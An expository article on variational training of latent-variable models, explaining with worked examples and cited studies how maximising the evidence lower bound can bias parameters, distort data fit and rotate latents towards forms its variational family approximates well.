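# How variational training can improve its objective by changing the generative model instead of the inference

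## Latent-variable models, the evidence lower bound and three meanings of correct inference

A latent-variable model is a probability model that accounts for observed data using unobserved quantities, called latent variables. For example, a doctor can observe a patient's fever and cough but must infer the disease that causes them. Medical statisticians build models of this kind when no perfect test exists for a condition. They treat each patient's true condition as a latent variable and link it by probabilities to the results of several imperfect tests, as *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* describes. Factor analysis and many of the neural networks that generate images are also latent-variable models.

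The usual way to fit such a model is to choose the parameters that make the observed data as probable as possible. For large models nobody can compute that probability, so variational training maximises a lower bound on it instead. The bound falls short by exactly the error of the approximate method used to infer the latent variables. Training adjusts the model and the inference method together, so the error can shrink because the inference method improves, or because the model changes into one that the same limited method can approximate more accurately.

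### One disease, one symptom

Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, and 80% of patients with flu have a fever, as do 10% of those without flu. Let x be what the clinic observes (fever or no fever) and z be what it does not (flu or no flu). The *prior* p(z) is the probability of each latent value before any observation, here 0.1 for flu. The distribution p(x|z) gives the probability of each observation for each latent value. Together, p(z) and p(x|z) form the *generative model*, whose adjustable parameters are written θ (theta). Neural-network researchers call p(x|z) the *decoder*, and loosely use the same term for the whole generative model.

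Summing over the latent variable gives the *marginal likelihood* p(x), the probability that the model assigns to an observation. For a fever, this is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. Bayes' rule then gives the *model posterior* p(z|x), the distribution over latent values given the observation. The posterior probability of flu given a fever is 0.08/0.17, or about 0.47. This figure follows from the three numbers in the model, so its accuracy depends on theirs.

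The sum for the clinic had two terms. The medical network QMR-DT covers about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, and because a patient can have any combination of diseases, its sum has roughly 2^600 terms. In *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, Jaakkola and Jordan (2011) explain that positive findings make exact calculation difficult. Diseases that were independent stay independent after a symptom turns out to be absent, but a positive finding makes all the diseases that could have caused it depend on one another. The time needed for exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of positive findings. Exact algorithms could handle about 20, while the difficult diagnostic cases that Jaakkola and Jordan used had a median of 36. They estimated that exact calculation would take an average of 50 years per case on the computers of the time.

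When the decoder is a neural network, the sum becomes an integral with no closed form. Chen (2025) points out in *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* that averaging p(x|z) over latent values drawn from the prior helps little, since few draws land where p(x|z) is appreciable. The joint probability p(x,z) = p(x|z)p(z) is easy to compute, and the posterior is p(z|x) = p(x,z)/p(x), so knowing either the posterior or the marginal likelihood p(x) would give the other. Kingma and Welling (2019) note in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* that both are intractable in deep models.

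### The bound and its two forms

Variational methods replace the model posterior with a simpler distribution, q(z|x). The analyst chooses a *variational family*, the set of distributions that q may come from. A common choice is the mean-field Gaussian family, in which each latent coordinate has its own mean and variance and is independent of the others. Searching the family separately for each data point is slow when there are many data points. An *inference network*, or *encoder*, with parameters φ (phi) instead takes x as input and outputs the means and variances of q(z|x) in one pass. Researchers call this *amortized inference* because the computation spent training one network is spread over all data points. A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of a neural decoder and a neural encoder trained jointly.

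The mismatch between two distributions has a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(z) − log p(z)]

Here E_q is the average over values of z drawn from q. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric in q and p.

The derivation of the bound, in the version Kingma and Welling give, starts from the fact that log p(x) does not depend on z, so averaging it over q changes nothing. Replace p(x) by p(x,z)/p(z|x), then multiply and divide by q(z|x):

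log p(x) = E_q[log p(x,z) − log q(z|x)] + E_q[log q(z|x) − log p(z|x)]

The second average is the KL divergence from q to the model posterior, which cannot be negative. The first average is therefore never larger than log p(x), and it is the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO. Splitting p(x,z) into p(x|z)p(z) gives one standard form, and rearranging the line above gives the other:

ELBO = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

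ELBO = log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

The upper form is used for computation because it doesn't require the intractable p(x) or p(z|x). Its first term measures how well latent values drawn from q reconstruct the observation, and its second measures how much q differs from the prior. The lower form isn't useful for computation, but it shows that the bound is lower than the log-likelihood by exactly the inference error.

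The two forms give the same value in the clinic example. Suppose the encoder gives flu a probability of 0.3 given a fever, instead of 0.47. With natural logarithms, the upper form is −1.68 − 0.15 = −1.83. In the lower form, log 0.17 is −1.77 and the KL divergence between the encoder's answer and the model posterior is 0.06, so the value is −1.77 − 0.06 = −1.83.

### What each set of parameters can change

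When the generative model is fixed and only the encoder parameters φ change, log p(x) is constant, so the ELBO can rise only if inference improves, meaning that the KL divergence to the model posterior falls. *Generative Models* (2026) states this equivalence.

Now hold φ fixed and adjust θ. Both terms of the lower form depend on θ, since p(z|x) is the posterior of whatever the generative model currently is. Differentiating gives

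∇θ ELBO = ∇θ log p(x) − ∇θ KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

so a step on the model follows the likelihood gradient plus a pull towards models whose posterior lies closer to the present q. Training code never shows the two parts separately. It computes the same gradient as E_q[∇θ log p(x,z)], an average over latent values that the encoder proposes. The gradient of log p(x) is that same average taken under the model posterior, so the KL part is the difference that averaging over the wrong distribution makes.

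Take a feverish patient and raise the model's fever rate among people without flu from 10% to 15%. The log-likelihood of this patient's fever goes up by 0.235. The model posterior for flu also drops, from 0.47 to 0.37, which brings it nearer to the encoder's unchanged 0.3, and the gap narrows by 0.049. The bound rises by the sum, 0.284. About a sixth of that rise looks like better inference, though the encoder gives the same answer as before. (Patients without a fever push the fever rate the other way, and training sums over everyone, but each patient's contribution has these two parts.)

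Maximising the ELBO need not improve both the generative model and q. Kingma and Welling describe it as getting two for one, because it approximately maximises the marginal likelihood, which improves the generative model, and reduces the KL divergence, which improves q. This is a fair summary of what the objective contains, but the divergence can also fall because the model posterior moved towards q. In *Filtering Variational Objectives*, Maddison, Lawson and colleagues (2017) state that with a restricted variational family, following the gradient of the KL term tends to reduce the model's capacity so that it matches the family's assumptions. They note that if q could be any distribution, the joint optimum would be the maximum-likelihood solution and the problem would disappear.

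*Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) reaches the same conclusion from the conditions for an optimum. The condition for the ELBO is the condition for maximum likelihood plus the derivative of the expected KL term, so one model can satisfy both only if it also minimises that term. In general it does not, so the model with the highest bound is not the maximum-likelihood estimate. Rohleff and Schropp (2026) make the same observation in *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* about models of how individual patients respond to drugs.

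### Exact expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation (EM), an older algorithm, avoids the pull. It alternates two steps. The E-step sets q equal to the model posterior under the current parameters, and the M-step holds that q fixed and chooses the θ that maximises the ELBO. Neal and Hinton showed in *A View of the EM Algorithm* that both steps maximise the same function, the E-step over distributions on the latent variables and the M-step over the parameters.

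After an exact E-step the gap is zero. Because a KL divergence cannot be negative, the model update that follows can only leave the gap unchanged or widen it, so none of the bound's rise can come from a narrowing gap. If we repeat the clinic's change of fever rate with q at the exact 0.47, the log-likelihood again rises by 0.235, but the posterior moves away from q and a gap of 0.020 opens, so the bound rises by only 0.215. The bound therefore rises by less than the log-likelihood, whereas with the encoder's 0.3 it rose by more.

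Chen writes the M-step as maximising the log-likelihood minus a penalty, the KL divergence from the old posterior to the new one. The penalty starts at zero, so EM never lowers the likelihood. If the bound starts below the log-likelihood, this guarantee is lost, because the log-likelihood can fall by almost as much as the gap between them narrows while the bound still rises. Tightness also matters for small steps. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) notes that the gradients of the ELBO and the log-likelihood coincide where the bound is tight, because a divergence has zero slope at its minimum.

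Exact EM needs the model posterior at every E-step, and we introduced q because that posterior was unavailable.

### Two parts of the gap

The whole shortfall, log p(x) − ELBO, is the *inference gap*. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split it by asking what the best member of the variational family would achieve on each data point separately. Call that member q*. Then

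log p(x) − ELBO(q) = [log p(x) − ELBO(q*)] + [ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q)]

The first bracket is the *approximation gap*. No search within the family can remove it, because the family does not contain the model posterior. In QMR-DT, for example, if flu or malaria could explain a patient's fever, learning that the patient does not have malaria makes flu more likely. The two diseases are therefore dependent under the model posterior, and no distribution that treats them as independent can match it.

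The second bracket is the *amortization gap*, the further loss from using one shared network instead of a separate search for each data point. In *Variational Inference and Learning II*, lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, Gutmann (2025) gives a reason to expect this loss. Training maximises the sum of the bounds over the dataset, not the bound for any single point, so the network will work better for some points than for others. He expects the loss to be larger on new data. In the clinic example, q could assign any probability to flu, so the approximation gap was zero and the whole 0.06 was amortization gap.

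Both brackets contain the model posterior, so both depend on θ. Changing the decoder can make the posterior easier for the variational family to represent, or easier for the inference network to predict from x.

### Three questions about a fitted model

Someone who asks whether a trained model "gets the latent variables right" may be asking any of three things.

- *Data fit*: does p(x) match the distribution of the observed data?
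- *Inference accuracy*: does q(z|x) match the model posterior p(z|x)?
- *Latent correctness*: does the model posterior match what is true of the quantity of interest, such as whether the patient has flu?

Data fit compares the model with the data, and inference accuracy compares two distributions within the trained system, q and p(z|x). Only latent correctness refers to the world beyond the data and the model. This difference is easy to miss because papers on variational autoencoders, including Kingma and Welling's and Cremer and colleagues', call p(z|x) the "true posterior". Here "true" means true to the current generative model. In posterior collapse, for example, the latents carry no information, yet q can match p(z|x) exactly.

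Suppose the clinic's records show fever in 17% of patients. The model above fits that rate exactly, but so does one in which the state labelled "flu" has a prevalence of 90% and a fever rate of 10%, while everyone else has a fever rate of 80%. Inference can be exact in both models even though their answers are very different. *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* describes such pairs as "mirror images" with the same likelihood and fit. Choosing between them requires knowledge from outside the fitted model, but the paper observes that the choice is usually easy because one model agrees far better with what people already know about the tests.

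Other ambiguities are less benign than swapped labels. *Latent Class Analysis*, reviewing work on diagnostic tests, reports that different assumptions about how test errors depend on one another lead to substantially different estimates of accuracy and prevalence. With ten or fewer tests, two common forms of that dependence are typically very hard to distinguish using the data.

Deep models have far more freedom to change p(z|x) without changing p(x). Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, give the example of a spherical Gaussian prior, which rotation leaves unchanged. If the latent space is rotated and the decoder applies the rotation as its first operation, p(x) stays the same but p(z|x) changes, because each observation now comes from a different z. They conclude that fitting the data guarantees a meaningful distribution over x but, in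 general, guarantees nothing about the other distributions the model has learned. Learning the prior along with the other parameters does not by itself solve the problem. For the models treated in *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026), the data then almost never determine the parameters exactly, though the remaining ambiguity vanishes as the number of observed variables grows.

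How much this matters depends on what the latent variables are for. According to Chen, image generators use them to build a flexible distribution, and their meaning is often secondary, whereas in factor analysis they represent constructs that a scientist wants to measure.

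## How the bound moves parameters away from the best fit

The clinic example showed one change to one parameter. It is easier to see where training settles in a model small enough that we can calculate exactly which parameter value maximizes the ELBO and which maximizes the likelihood.

### One parameter, solved exactly

Let the latent z come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let x be z plus Gaussian noise of variance s. Only s is unknown. Under this model x has variance 1 + s. Suppose the true s is 1 and the data are unlimited, so the observed variance is 2. Maximum likelihood sets 1 + s equal to 2, which gives the correct value, s = 1.

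The variational family consists of Gaussians with a fixed variance of 0.2 and a mean that can be set separately for each data point. The model posterior has mean x/(1+s) and variance s/(1+s). At the true s, the posterior variance is 0.5, so every q in the family is too narrow.

Write m for the mean of q. In the form of the ELBO used for computation, the reconstruction term contributes −½ ln s − [(x−m)² + 0.2]/(2s), and the KL divergence to the prior contributes −m²/2 plus terms that depend on neither s nor m. The best m is the posterior mean, x/(1+s). With that choice the terms containing x combine into −x²/(2(1+s)), and since x² averages 2, the average bound per data point is

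ELBO(s) = −½ ln s − 1/(1+s) − 0.1/s + constant

The term 0.1/s comes from the width of q. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by s² gives

s/2 = s²/(1+s)² + 0.1

which has one solution, s ≈ 0.314. The model with the highest bound therefore predicts a variance of 1.31 for data whose variance is 2. In nats (units of the natural logarithm) per data point, and leaving out a constant that all the models share, the accounts look like this:

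| | True model, s = 1 | Highest ELBO, s = 0.314 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −0.847 | −0.897 | −0.051 |
| Inference gap | 0.158 | 0.008 | −0.151 |
| ELBO | −1.005 | −0.905 | +0.100 |

Training worsens the fit by 0.051 nats but shrinks the gap between q and the model posterior by 0.151 nats. The gap shrinks because the variance of the model posterior drops from 0.5 to 0.24, while the variance of q stays at 0.2.

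Inferences about z get worse as a result. For an observation of x = 2, the true model gives z a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The trained system gives a mean of 1.52 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so its estimate is too high and its uncertainty too small. Comparing q with the trained model's posterior would show almost no error.

If q has variance 0.5, the 0.1 in the equation becomes 0.25 and the solution is s = 1. This family contains the true model's posterior, so the best fit and the tightest bound are at the same s. If q has variance 0.8, which is too wide, the solution is about 1.53. The noise moves in whichever direction brings the posterior's width closer to q's. More data doesn't help, because each new data point adds its own latent variable and its own gap, so the loss in fit and the reduction in the gap grow together.

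### A large gap can be harmless

The bound can peak at the maximum-likelihood estimate only if the gap between the bound and the log-likelihood is flat there. Any slope in the gap shifts the peak, because the log-likelihood is level at its maximum. A small enough step in the direction that narrows the gap reduces the gap by more than it lowers the log-likelihood, so the bound rises.

The bound moves the estimate of s because the gap changes with s, not because the gap is large. Suppose an inference method returns the correct posterior mean and 40% of the correct posterior variance at every s. At s = 1 this gives the same q as before, with variance 0.2 and a gap of 0.158. The divergence between two Gaussians with equal means depends only on the ratio of their variances, so the gap is 0.158 at every s. The bound is therefore the log-likelihood minus a constant, and it peaks at s = 1. In the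 first example the gap at s = 1 was also 0.158, but it changed with s, and the estimate fell by more than two thirds.

A gap of zero at the true parameters is also safe, at least with unlimited data, because those parameters then both maximise the likelihood and minimise the gap. Between these two cases, a small gap is safe only if it is also small compared with the likelihood that would be lost by changing the parameters.

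Turner and Sahani (2011) developed this argument in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time-series models*. They first gave a one-parameter example in which the bound and the likelihood peak at different parameter values, then analysed parameter learning in simple time series. They found systematic biases and were surprised that a crude approximation such as mean-field can bias the parameters less than a structured one that keeps more of the posterior's dependence.

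### Two chains and two time steps

The model behind that result has two latent chains and two time steps, so it is small enough that its exact likelihoods can be written down in the limit of infinite data. Each chain has a value at step 1 and a related value at step 2. The only observation at each step is a weighted sum of the two chains' values plus noise, so the model has four latent values and two observations.

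All the distributions are Gaussian, so the gap has a closed form. Let Λ be the precision matrix of the model posterior, meaning the inverse of its covariance matrix. A factorised q splits the latents into blocks and treats the blocks as independent. The best such q has the correct means, and each block's precision is the matching block of Λ. The gap is then

½ [ sum over blocks of ln det(block of Λ) − ln det Λ ]

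and it is the same for every observation.

In this example, each chain has variance 1 at both steps and a correlation of 0.7 between steps, the weights are 1, and the observation noise has variance 0.25. There are three natural ways to factorise q. The first makes the two time steps independent but keeps the dependence between chains within a step. The second makes the chains independent but keeps each chain's dependence over time. The third, mean-field, makes all four values independent. Maximising each bound over one parameter at a time, with the others held at their true values, gives the following estimates. Gaps are in nats per two-step sequence, and both chains share the same weight.

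| q treats as independent | Gap at the truth | Correlation over time (true 0.70) | Noise variance (true 0.25) | Weight (true 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.01 |
| Chains | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1.35 | 0.74 |
| All four values | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

For the correlation over time, the tightest bound gives by far the worst estimate and the loosest gives the best.

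When q treats the two time steps as independent, the bound is looser if the chains change slowly, because the values at the two steps are then strongly dependent. Lowering the correlation between steps tightens the bound, so its estimate drops to 0.33. This q can still represent how the chains depend on each other within each step, so changing the noise and weights would improve the bound little.

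A q that treats the chains as independent has the same problem here as with flu and malaria in QMR-DT. Once the sum is known, a higher value for one chain implies a lower value for the other. More noise or smaller weights make the sum less informative and weaken this dependence, which explains the noise variance of 1.35 and the weight of 0.74. Using this q also pushes the correlation over time upward, because if each chain had the same value at both steps, q would neglect only one such dependence between the chains instead of two.

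Mean-field ignores both kinds of dependence. Its gap must be the largest, since either of the other families can represent anything it can. But its two errors change the gap in opposite directions as the correlation over time varies. Near 0.7 these changes almost cancel, so the gap is nearly flat.

This is partly luck. With a true correlation of 0.9, the mean-field estimate is 0.80 and the estimate from independent chains is 0.93, so the richer family is more accurate. For the noise variance, mean-field is much worse than independent time steps even in the table above. Simpler approximations are therefore not reliably less biased, and comparing how tight two bounds are at the true parameters doesn't show which approximation is better for learning parameters.

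### Vanishing components and estimates that never converge

An extreme way to make a posterior easier to approximate is to stop using part of the model. *Local minima, symmetry-breaking, and model pruning in variational free energy minimization* (MacKay, 2001) describes this for mixture models, which explain data as coming from several overlapping groups, or components. Variational training can switch off components that exact inference would have kept using. A component that explains no data has a posterior equal to its prior, which a factorised q can match exactly. Losing a component doesn't always worsen the fit. In a factor-analysis example from *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), mean-field training removes a spare latent dimension and the likelihood stays at its maximum.

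Bayesian neural networks, which treat the network's weights as latent variables, show a similar effect. In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) fitted networks of 50 hidden units with a mean-field Gaussian over the weights. On a dataset of Boston house prices, 39 of the 50 units ended with an output weight confidently near zero and with incoming weights distributed exactly as in the prior. If a unit's output weight is zero, its incoming weights don't affect any prediction, so the data don't constrain them and their posterior reverts to the prior. Keeping a single output weight near zero therefore reduces the KL term, because the unit's many incoming weights can match the prior and add nothing to it.

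During that training run, the bound improved steadily, but predictions first improved and then got worse. This happened on both the training data and the test data, whereas overfitting would have worsened predictions only on the test data.

To test whether the optimiser was causing the pruning, Trippe and Turner generated data from a network of the same design and started q at the true weights with very little uncertainty. Training still pruned units, though fewer when there were more data. They also compared variational families on six small regression datasets. A family with full covariance within each layer predicted worse than mean-field on five of them and about equally well on the sixth, although it includes mean-field as a special case. The comparison is imperfect because the full-covariance family could not use a noise-reduction technique that the others used in training. Trippe and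 Turner link the pruning to Turner and Sahani's account of parameter bias.

This is strictly a related case, because with every weight treated as latent and the prior held fixed, the marginal likelihood of the data is constant and training changes only q. The harm comes from where q concentrates within the posterior.

When the width of the prior is also learned, the model can shift. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (Ober, 2022) shows this in a Bayesian linear regression with 12 features. A q with full covariance recovers the true standard deviation of the prior on the weights, 0.155, while a mean-field q gives 0.092 and a worse bound. A smaller value makes sense because a narrower prior has more influence relative to the data, and this prior treats the weights as independent, so it draws the posterior towards a shape that mean-field can represent.

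Statisticians expect an estimator, at a minimum, to be consistent, meaning that it converges to the true value as data accumulate. Wang and Titterington (2004), in *Lack of consistency of mean field and variational Bayes approximations for state space models*, studied linear models of a latent state that evolves over time. They proved that the mean-field estimator is consistent when the noise variances are small enough, but not in general. Variational Bayes, which approximates a distribution over the parameters as well as the states, can also be inconsistent.

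According to *Structured Variational Inference in Bayesian State-Space Models*, that result motivated Barber and Chiappa in 2007 to use an approximation that keeps the dependence between successive states and factorises only between the states and the fixed parameters. *A Note on the Accuracy of Variational Bayes in State Space Models* (2021) supports the general idea. It examines a broad range of such models and finds that methods that avoid approximating the states estimate the fixed parameters more accurately than methods that approximate them. Its numerical results also show that these differences in accuracy often have little effect on predictions. People who only want forecasts may therefore never notice the bias, but it matters for interpreting the parameters.

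### When the fit itself suffers

The models so far have had few parameters, and a neural decoder has far more freedom. It might find another model that fits equally well and has simpler posteriors, in which case the data fit would survive intact. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks*, asked when this escape is closed. They work with the mean-field Gaussian family and write the objective as a sum of two costs. Up to a constant,

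−ELBO = KL(data distribution ‖ p(x)) + average of KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

The first term measures misfit and the second is the inference gap. The first term is zero at the true model, so only the inference gap remains.

They argue that the model with the highest ELBO will fit the data noticeably badly when two conditions hold together:

- Under the true model, a mean-field Gaussian approximates the posterior poorly for a large share of the data.
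- No other decoder within reach fits the data well and has simpler posteriors.

Their theorem gives a formal version. If some decoder reduces the gap by more than it adds in misfit, and no decoder that achieves such a reduction fits the data perfectly, then the global optimum of the ELBO doesn't fit perfectly either. The proof takes a few lines, since the first condition already places the true model below the optimum. The theorem guarantees some misfit, but it might be too small to matter. They also conjecture, with supporting examples, that both conditions are *necessary* for serious damage.

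The first example from Yacoby and colleagues is a linear model with two latents and two observed quantities. The decoder's matrix must be triangular, so the first observed quantity depends only on the first latent, while the second depends on both. The observed quantities have a correlation of about 0.61. Given an observation, the latents have a correlation of about −0.81, which a mean-field q cannot represent. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the resulting gap is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which accounts for the entire gap of 0.532 that they report at the true parameters.

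At the global optimum the cost is 0.196. The only way to reduce the dependence between the latents is to weaken the second observed quantity's link to the first latent, which is also the only source of correlation in the data. Solving for the optimum with the published matrices gives a misfit of about 0.16 and a gap of about 0.03. The correlation falls from 0.61 in the data to about 0.12 in the learned model, so the model's samples largely lack the data's one salient feature. Without the triangular restriction, rotating the latents would have removed the dependence without worsening the fit.

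Because a restriction like that is artificial, they then gave the decoder far more capacity than it needed and looked for data that it would still fit poorly after training. In the Figure-8 data, a one-dimensional latent traces a curve shaped like an 8, with a little noise. A point near the crossing could have come from latent values near zero or at either extreme, so the posterior there has separate peaks, and many data points lie near the crossing. Any continuous way of tracing the curve has the same problem. The trained decoder bends the ends of the curve away from the crossing, which simplifies the posteriors but distorts the density.

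The Clusters data come from a smoothed staircase wrapped around a circle. Its flat stretches produce dense clusters, separated by sparse regions where the staircase is steep. A Gaussian q fits the posteriors badly, and again no simpler parameterisation exists. Training makes the steep parts gentler, so the model spreads probability into the regions between clusters. A system that used p(x) to flag unusual inputs would accept points from those regions as normal.

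Yacoby and colleagues also built datasets that each meet only one of the conditions. On a plain circle, the posterior has two peaks only in a small region where the ends of the curve meet, and few data points fall there. In another dataset, every posterior has two peaks, but there is an equivalent decoder with single-peaked posteriors. The learned distribution matched the data well in both cases.

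### Ruling out a failure of optimisation

A neural network that fits badly may have stopped at a poor local optimum. To rule this out, Yacoby and colleagues trained each model ten times. Five runs started from random parameters. The other five started with a decoder already trained to reproduce the true function and an encoder already optimised for that decoder. They kept the run with the highest ELBO on held-out data.

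If the true model had the highest bound, a run that started there could not reach a higher one. When such a run does end at a different model with a higher bound, maximizing the objective itself leads away from the true model. This holds whether or not the final model is the global optimum.

Two comparisons support this argument. A mean-field Gaussian trained with a scheme designed to escape poor local optima produced the same kind of distortion. Training with an importance-weighted bound, which behaves like a more flexible family, gave a better fit. On Figure-8, a nearest-neighbour test comparing samples from the model with the data gave 0.036 for this bound and 0.066 for the ordinary ELBO (lower is better).

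These results all come from synthetic data chosen to provoke the failure, mostly with one latent dimension and two observed ones. Yacoby and colleagues expect similar trouble where data lie on a sharply curved surface or fall into clusters that a very low-dimensional latent must represent. They say this is hard and perhaps impossible to confirm on real data, where the choice of gradient estimator or step size may matter as much as the variational family.

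### Learned noise and learned dimension

People often also choose the noise variance and the number of latent dimensions by maximising the ELBO, because they cannot compute the log likelihood. The gap between the ELBO and the log likelihood can then bias these two choices as well.

For Gaussian noise, the variance that maximises the bound is the average squared reconstruction error with the latents drawn from q, so an error in q directly affects the noise estimate. In the worked example above, the learned variance of 0.314 is the sum of 0.2 from the width of q and 0.114 from the distance between x and the mean of q.

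Yacoby and colleagues tested this on data from a smoothed staircase wrapped around a spiral, with a true noise variance of 0.010. They estimated the variance as 0.014 when they first trained the networks with the noise held at its true value, and as 0.020 when they learned everything together. The error was larger when the networks could adapt to the wrong noise level, as one would expect if the parameters were moving jointly towards a posterior that is easier to approximate. The noise estimate is too high here but was too low in the worked example, so there is no general correction.

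To test the effect of the number of latent dimensions, they embedded the Figure-8 and Clusters data linearly in five dimensions and trained models with one, two or three latents, learning the noise each time. The correct number is one, and the one-latent models started from the true model. On Figure-8, the negative ELBO on test data (lower is better) was −0.127 with one latent, −0.260 with two and −0.234 with three. On Clusters, it was 4.433, 4.385 and 4.377 respectively. The Clusters differences are about as large as the reported uncertainty, so the evidence that extra latents improve the objective comes mainly from Figure-8.

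The extra latents help because they account for some of the noise. This reduces the noise variance, so fewer distant latent values could have produced the same observation, and the posteriors lose their separate peaks. Each latent also becomes less informative. On Figure-8, the average mutual information between one latent and the data fell from 2.42 with one latent to 1.30 with three. Using the ELBO to choose the number of underlying factors in Figure-8 would give two, although the data came from one.

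## How the bound chooses among models that fit equally well

The triangular decoder in the last section fitted badly because its restriction ruled out the rotations that would have simplified its posteriors. Most decoders have no such restriction and can represent many models with exactly the same p(x). Maximum likelihood gives no reason to pick one of these models over another, but their ELBOs can still differ, only because of the inference gap. Variational training therefore picks the model whose posterior the variational family represents best, which need not be the model that generated the data.

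### A rotation that leaves the fit unchanged

Suppose two independent causes, z₁ and z₂, each follow a standard normal distribution. One unit of z₁ adds (1, 0) to a pair of measurements, and one unit of z₂ adds (0.6, 0.8). These two vectors are the columns of the decoder's matrix. Each measurement also has independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.25.

The two columns overlap, since both causes raise the first measurement. Their inner product is 0.6, and each has length 1. For a linear Gaussian model, the precision matrix of the posterior is the identity plus the columns' inner products divided by the noise variance. Here its diagonal entries are 5 and its off-diagonal entries are 2.4. The best mean-field q ignores the off-diagonal entries, so by the formula in the last section the gap is

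½ ln(25/19.24) ≈ 0.131 nats

where 19.24 is the determinant, 25 − 2.4².

The new latents u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are a 45-degree rotation of z₁ and z₂ (with a change of sign), so they are also independent standard normals. Their columns are orthogonal, so the off-diagonal entries of the precision matrix are zero and mean-field q is exact.

| | True causes | Rotated latents |
|---|---|---|
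| Columns | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | (1.13, 0.57) and (0.28, −0.57) |
| Variances of the two measurements | 1.61 and 0.89 | 1.61 and 0.89 |
| Covariance of the measurements | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Posterior correlation between latents | −0.48 | 0 |
| Inference gap (nats) | 0.131 | 0 |

No amount of data can distinguish the two models, because a Gaussian with mean zero is fully described by its variances and covariance. Yet each new latent mixes the true causes equally, and its correlation with each has a magnitude of about 0.71. The latents are therefore wrong even though the bound is exact and the likelihood is as high as it can be.

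Suppose z₁ is 1, z₂ is 0 and the noise happens to be zero, so the measurements are (1, 0). The true model's posterior means are 0.74 for the first cause and 0.12 for the second, which is roughly right. The trained model gives 0.61 and 0.44 for its two latents, and anyone who took them for the causes would conclude that both were active.

If a is the angle of rotation from the true model, the gap is ½ ln[(25 − 5.76 sin² 2a)/19.24]. The gap is largest at a = 0, so the true model has the lowest bound among these equally good fits. Because the two columns are equally long, a small rotation in either direction raises the bound, so training that starts at the true model will move away from it.

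More measurements would not help either, although they would reduce uncertainty about the latents. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, shows that latent factors in linear models stay uncertain and non-unique even after the rotation is settled, and become determinate only as the number of observed features grows without limit. In this example, each cause has a posterior variance of 0.26 under the true model, which extra measurements would lower. But if the causes overlap in the new measurements as they do in the old, the trained model's orthogonal latents would still be equal mixtures of the causes. Its posterior over those mixtures would narrow, while the gap at the true model would rise from 0.131 towards 0.223.

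*Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* finds that a rotation can remain undetermined even when training also learns the prior. This finding applies to decoders of binary data that apply a fixed function to weighted sums of the latents.

Stühmer, Turner and Nowozin ran the linear experiment in the other direction in *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They started from a maximum-likelihood solution with orthogonal columns, where the bound and the log-likelihood were both −17.82 nats. A 45-degree rotation left the log-likelihood unchanged but lowered the bound to −57.16. They call the effect relatively benign in linear models, and perhaps helpful, because it selects sensibly among solutions of equal likelihood. Yacoby and colleagues draw a more negative conclusion from the same analysis: the selected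 latents lose the meaning of the original ones. Both readings are fair, because orthogonal components give a tidy summary of the data but help identify its causes only if those causes have orthogonal effects.

### Why the directions are principal components

The rotated columns above point along (2, 1) and (1, −2), the principal components of the data. The first is the direction in which the measurements vary most, and the second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way of finding them, does not use q.

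Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, asked why neural VAEs show a similar alignment. The likelihood cannot explain the alignment, since a rotation leaves the likelihood unchanged. The ELBO is also unchanged if the encoder can rotate along with the decoder. But a mean-field Gaussian encoder generally cannot, because its covariance matrix must be diagonal and a rotation generally makes it non-diagonal. They call the alignment accidental because they assume that researchers adopted the diagonal form mainly for computational convenience.

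Their explanation starts from the form of the ELBO used for computation. The encoder encodes each latent with some noise. The KL divergence to the prior penalizes precision, while the decoder turns the noise into reconstruction error in proportion to the squared length of that latent's column. The best compromise is to encode latents with long columns more precisely. After that adjustment, the remaining error depends on the product of the column lengths.

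Rotating the latents changes the lengths of the columns but not the area they span (or the volume, with more than two latents). The product of the lengths is never smaller than that area, and it equals the area only when the columns are orthogonal. In the two-cause example, the area is 0.8. The true columns each have length 1, so their product is 1, while the rotated ones have lengths 1.26 and 0.63, with a product of 0.8.

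Rolínek and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with a decoder whose columns are (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1). The squared lengths are 50 and 3. If the two noise variances must multiply to 1, the smallest possible error is 2√(50 × 3), or about 24.5. After a 45-degree rotation, the squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest possible error is 52.4. The original columns are not quite orthogonal, so a rotation of about 5 degrees would reduce the error to 23.2.

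For a nonlinear decoder, the same argument applies to the Jacobian, the matrix whose columns each give the change in the output when one latent changes slightly. Rolínek and colleagues prove that, with the other parts of the objective held fixed, every minimum of this noise-induced error has orthogonal Jacobian columns at every data point. If the columns also differ in length, this orthogonality fixes the orientation of the latents.

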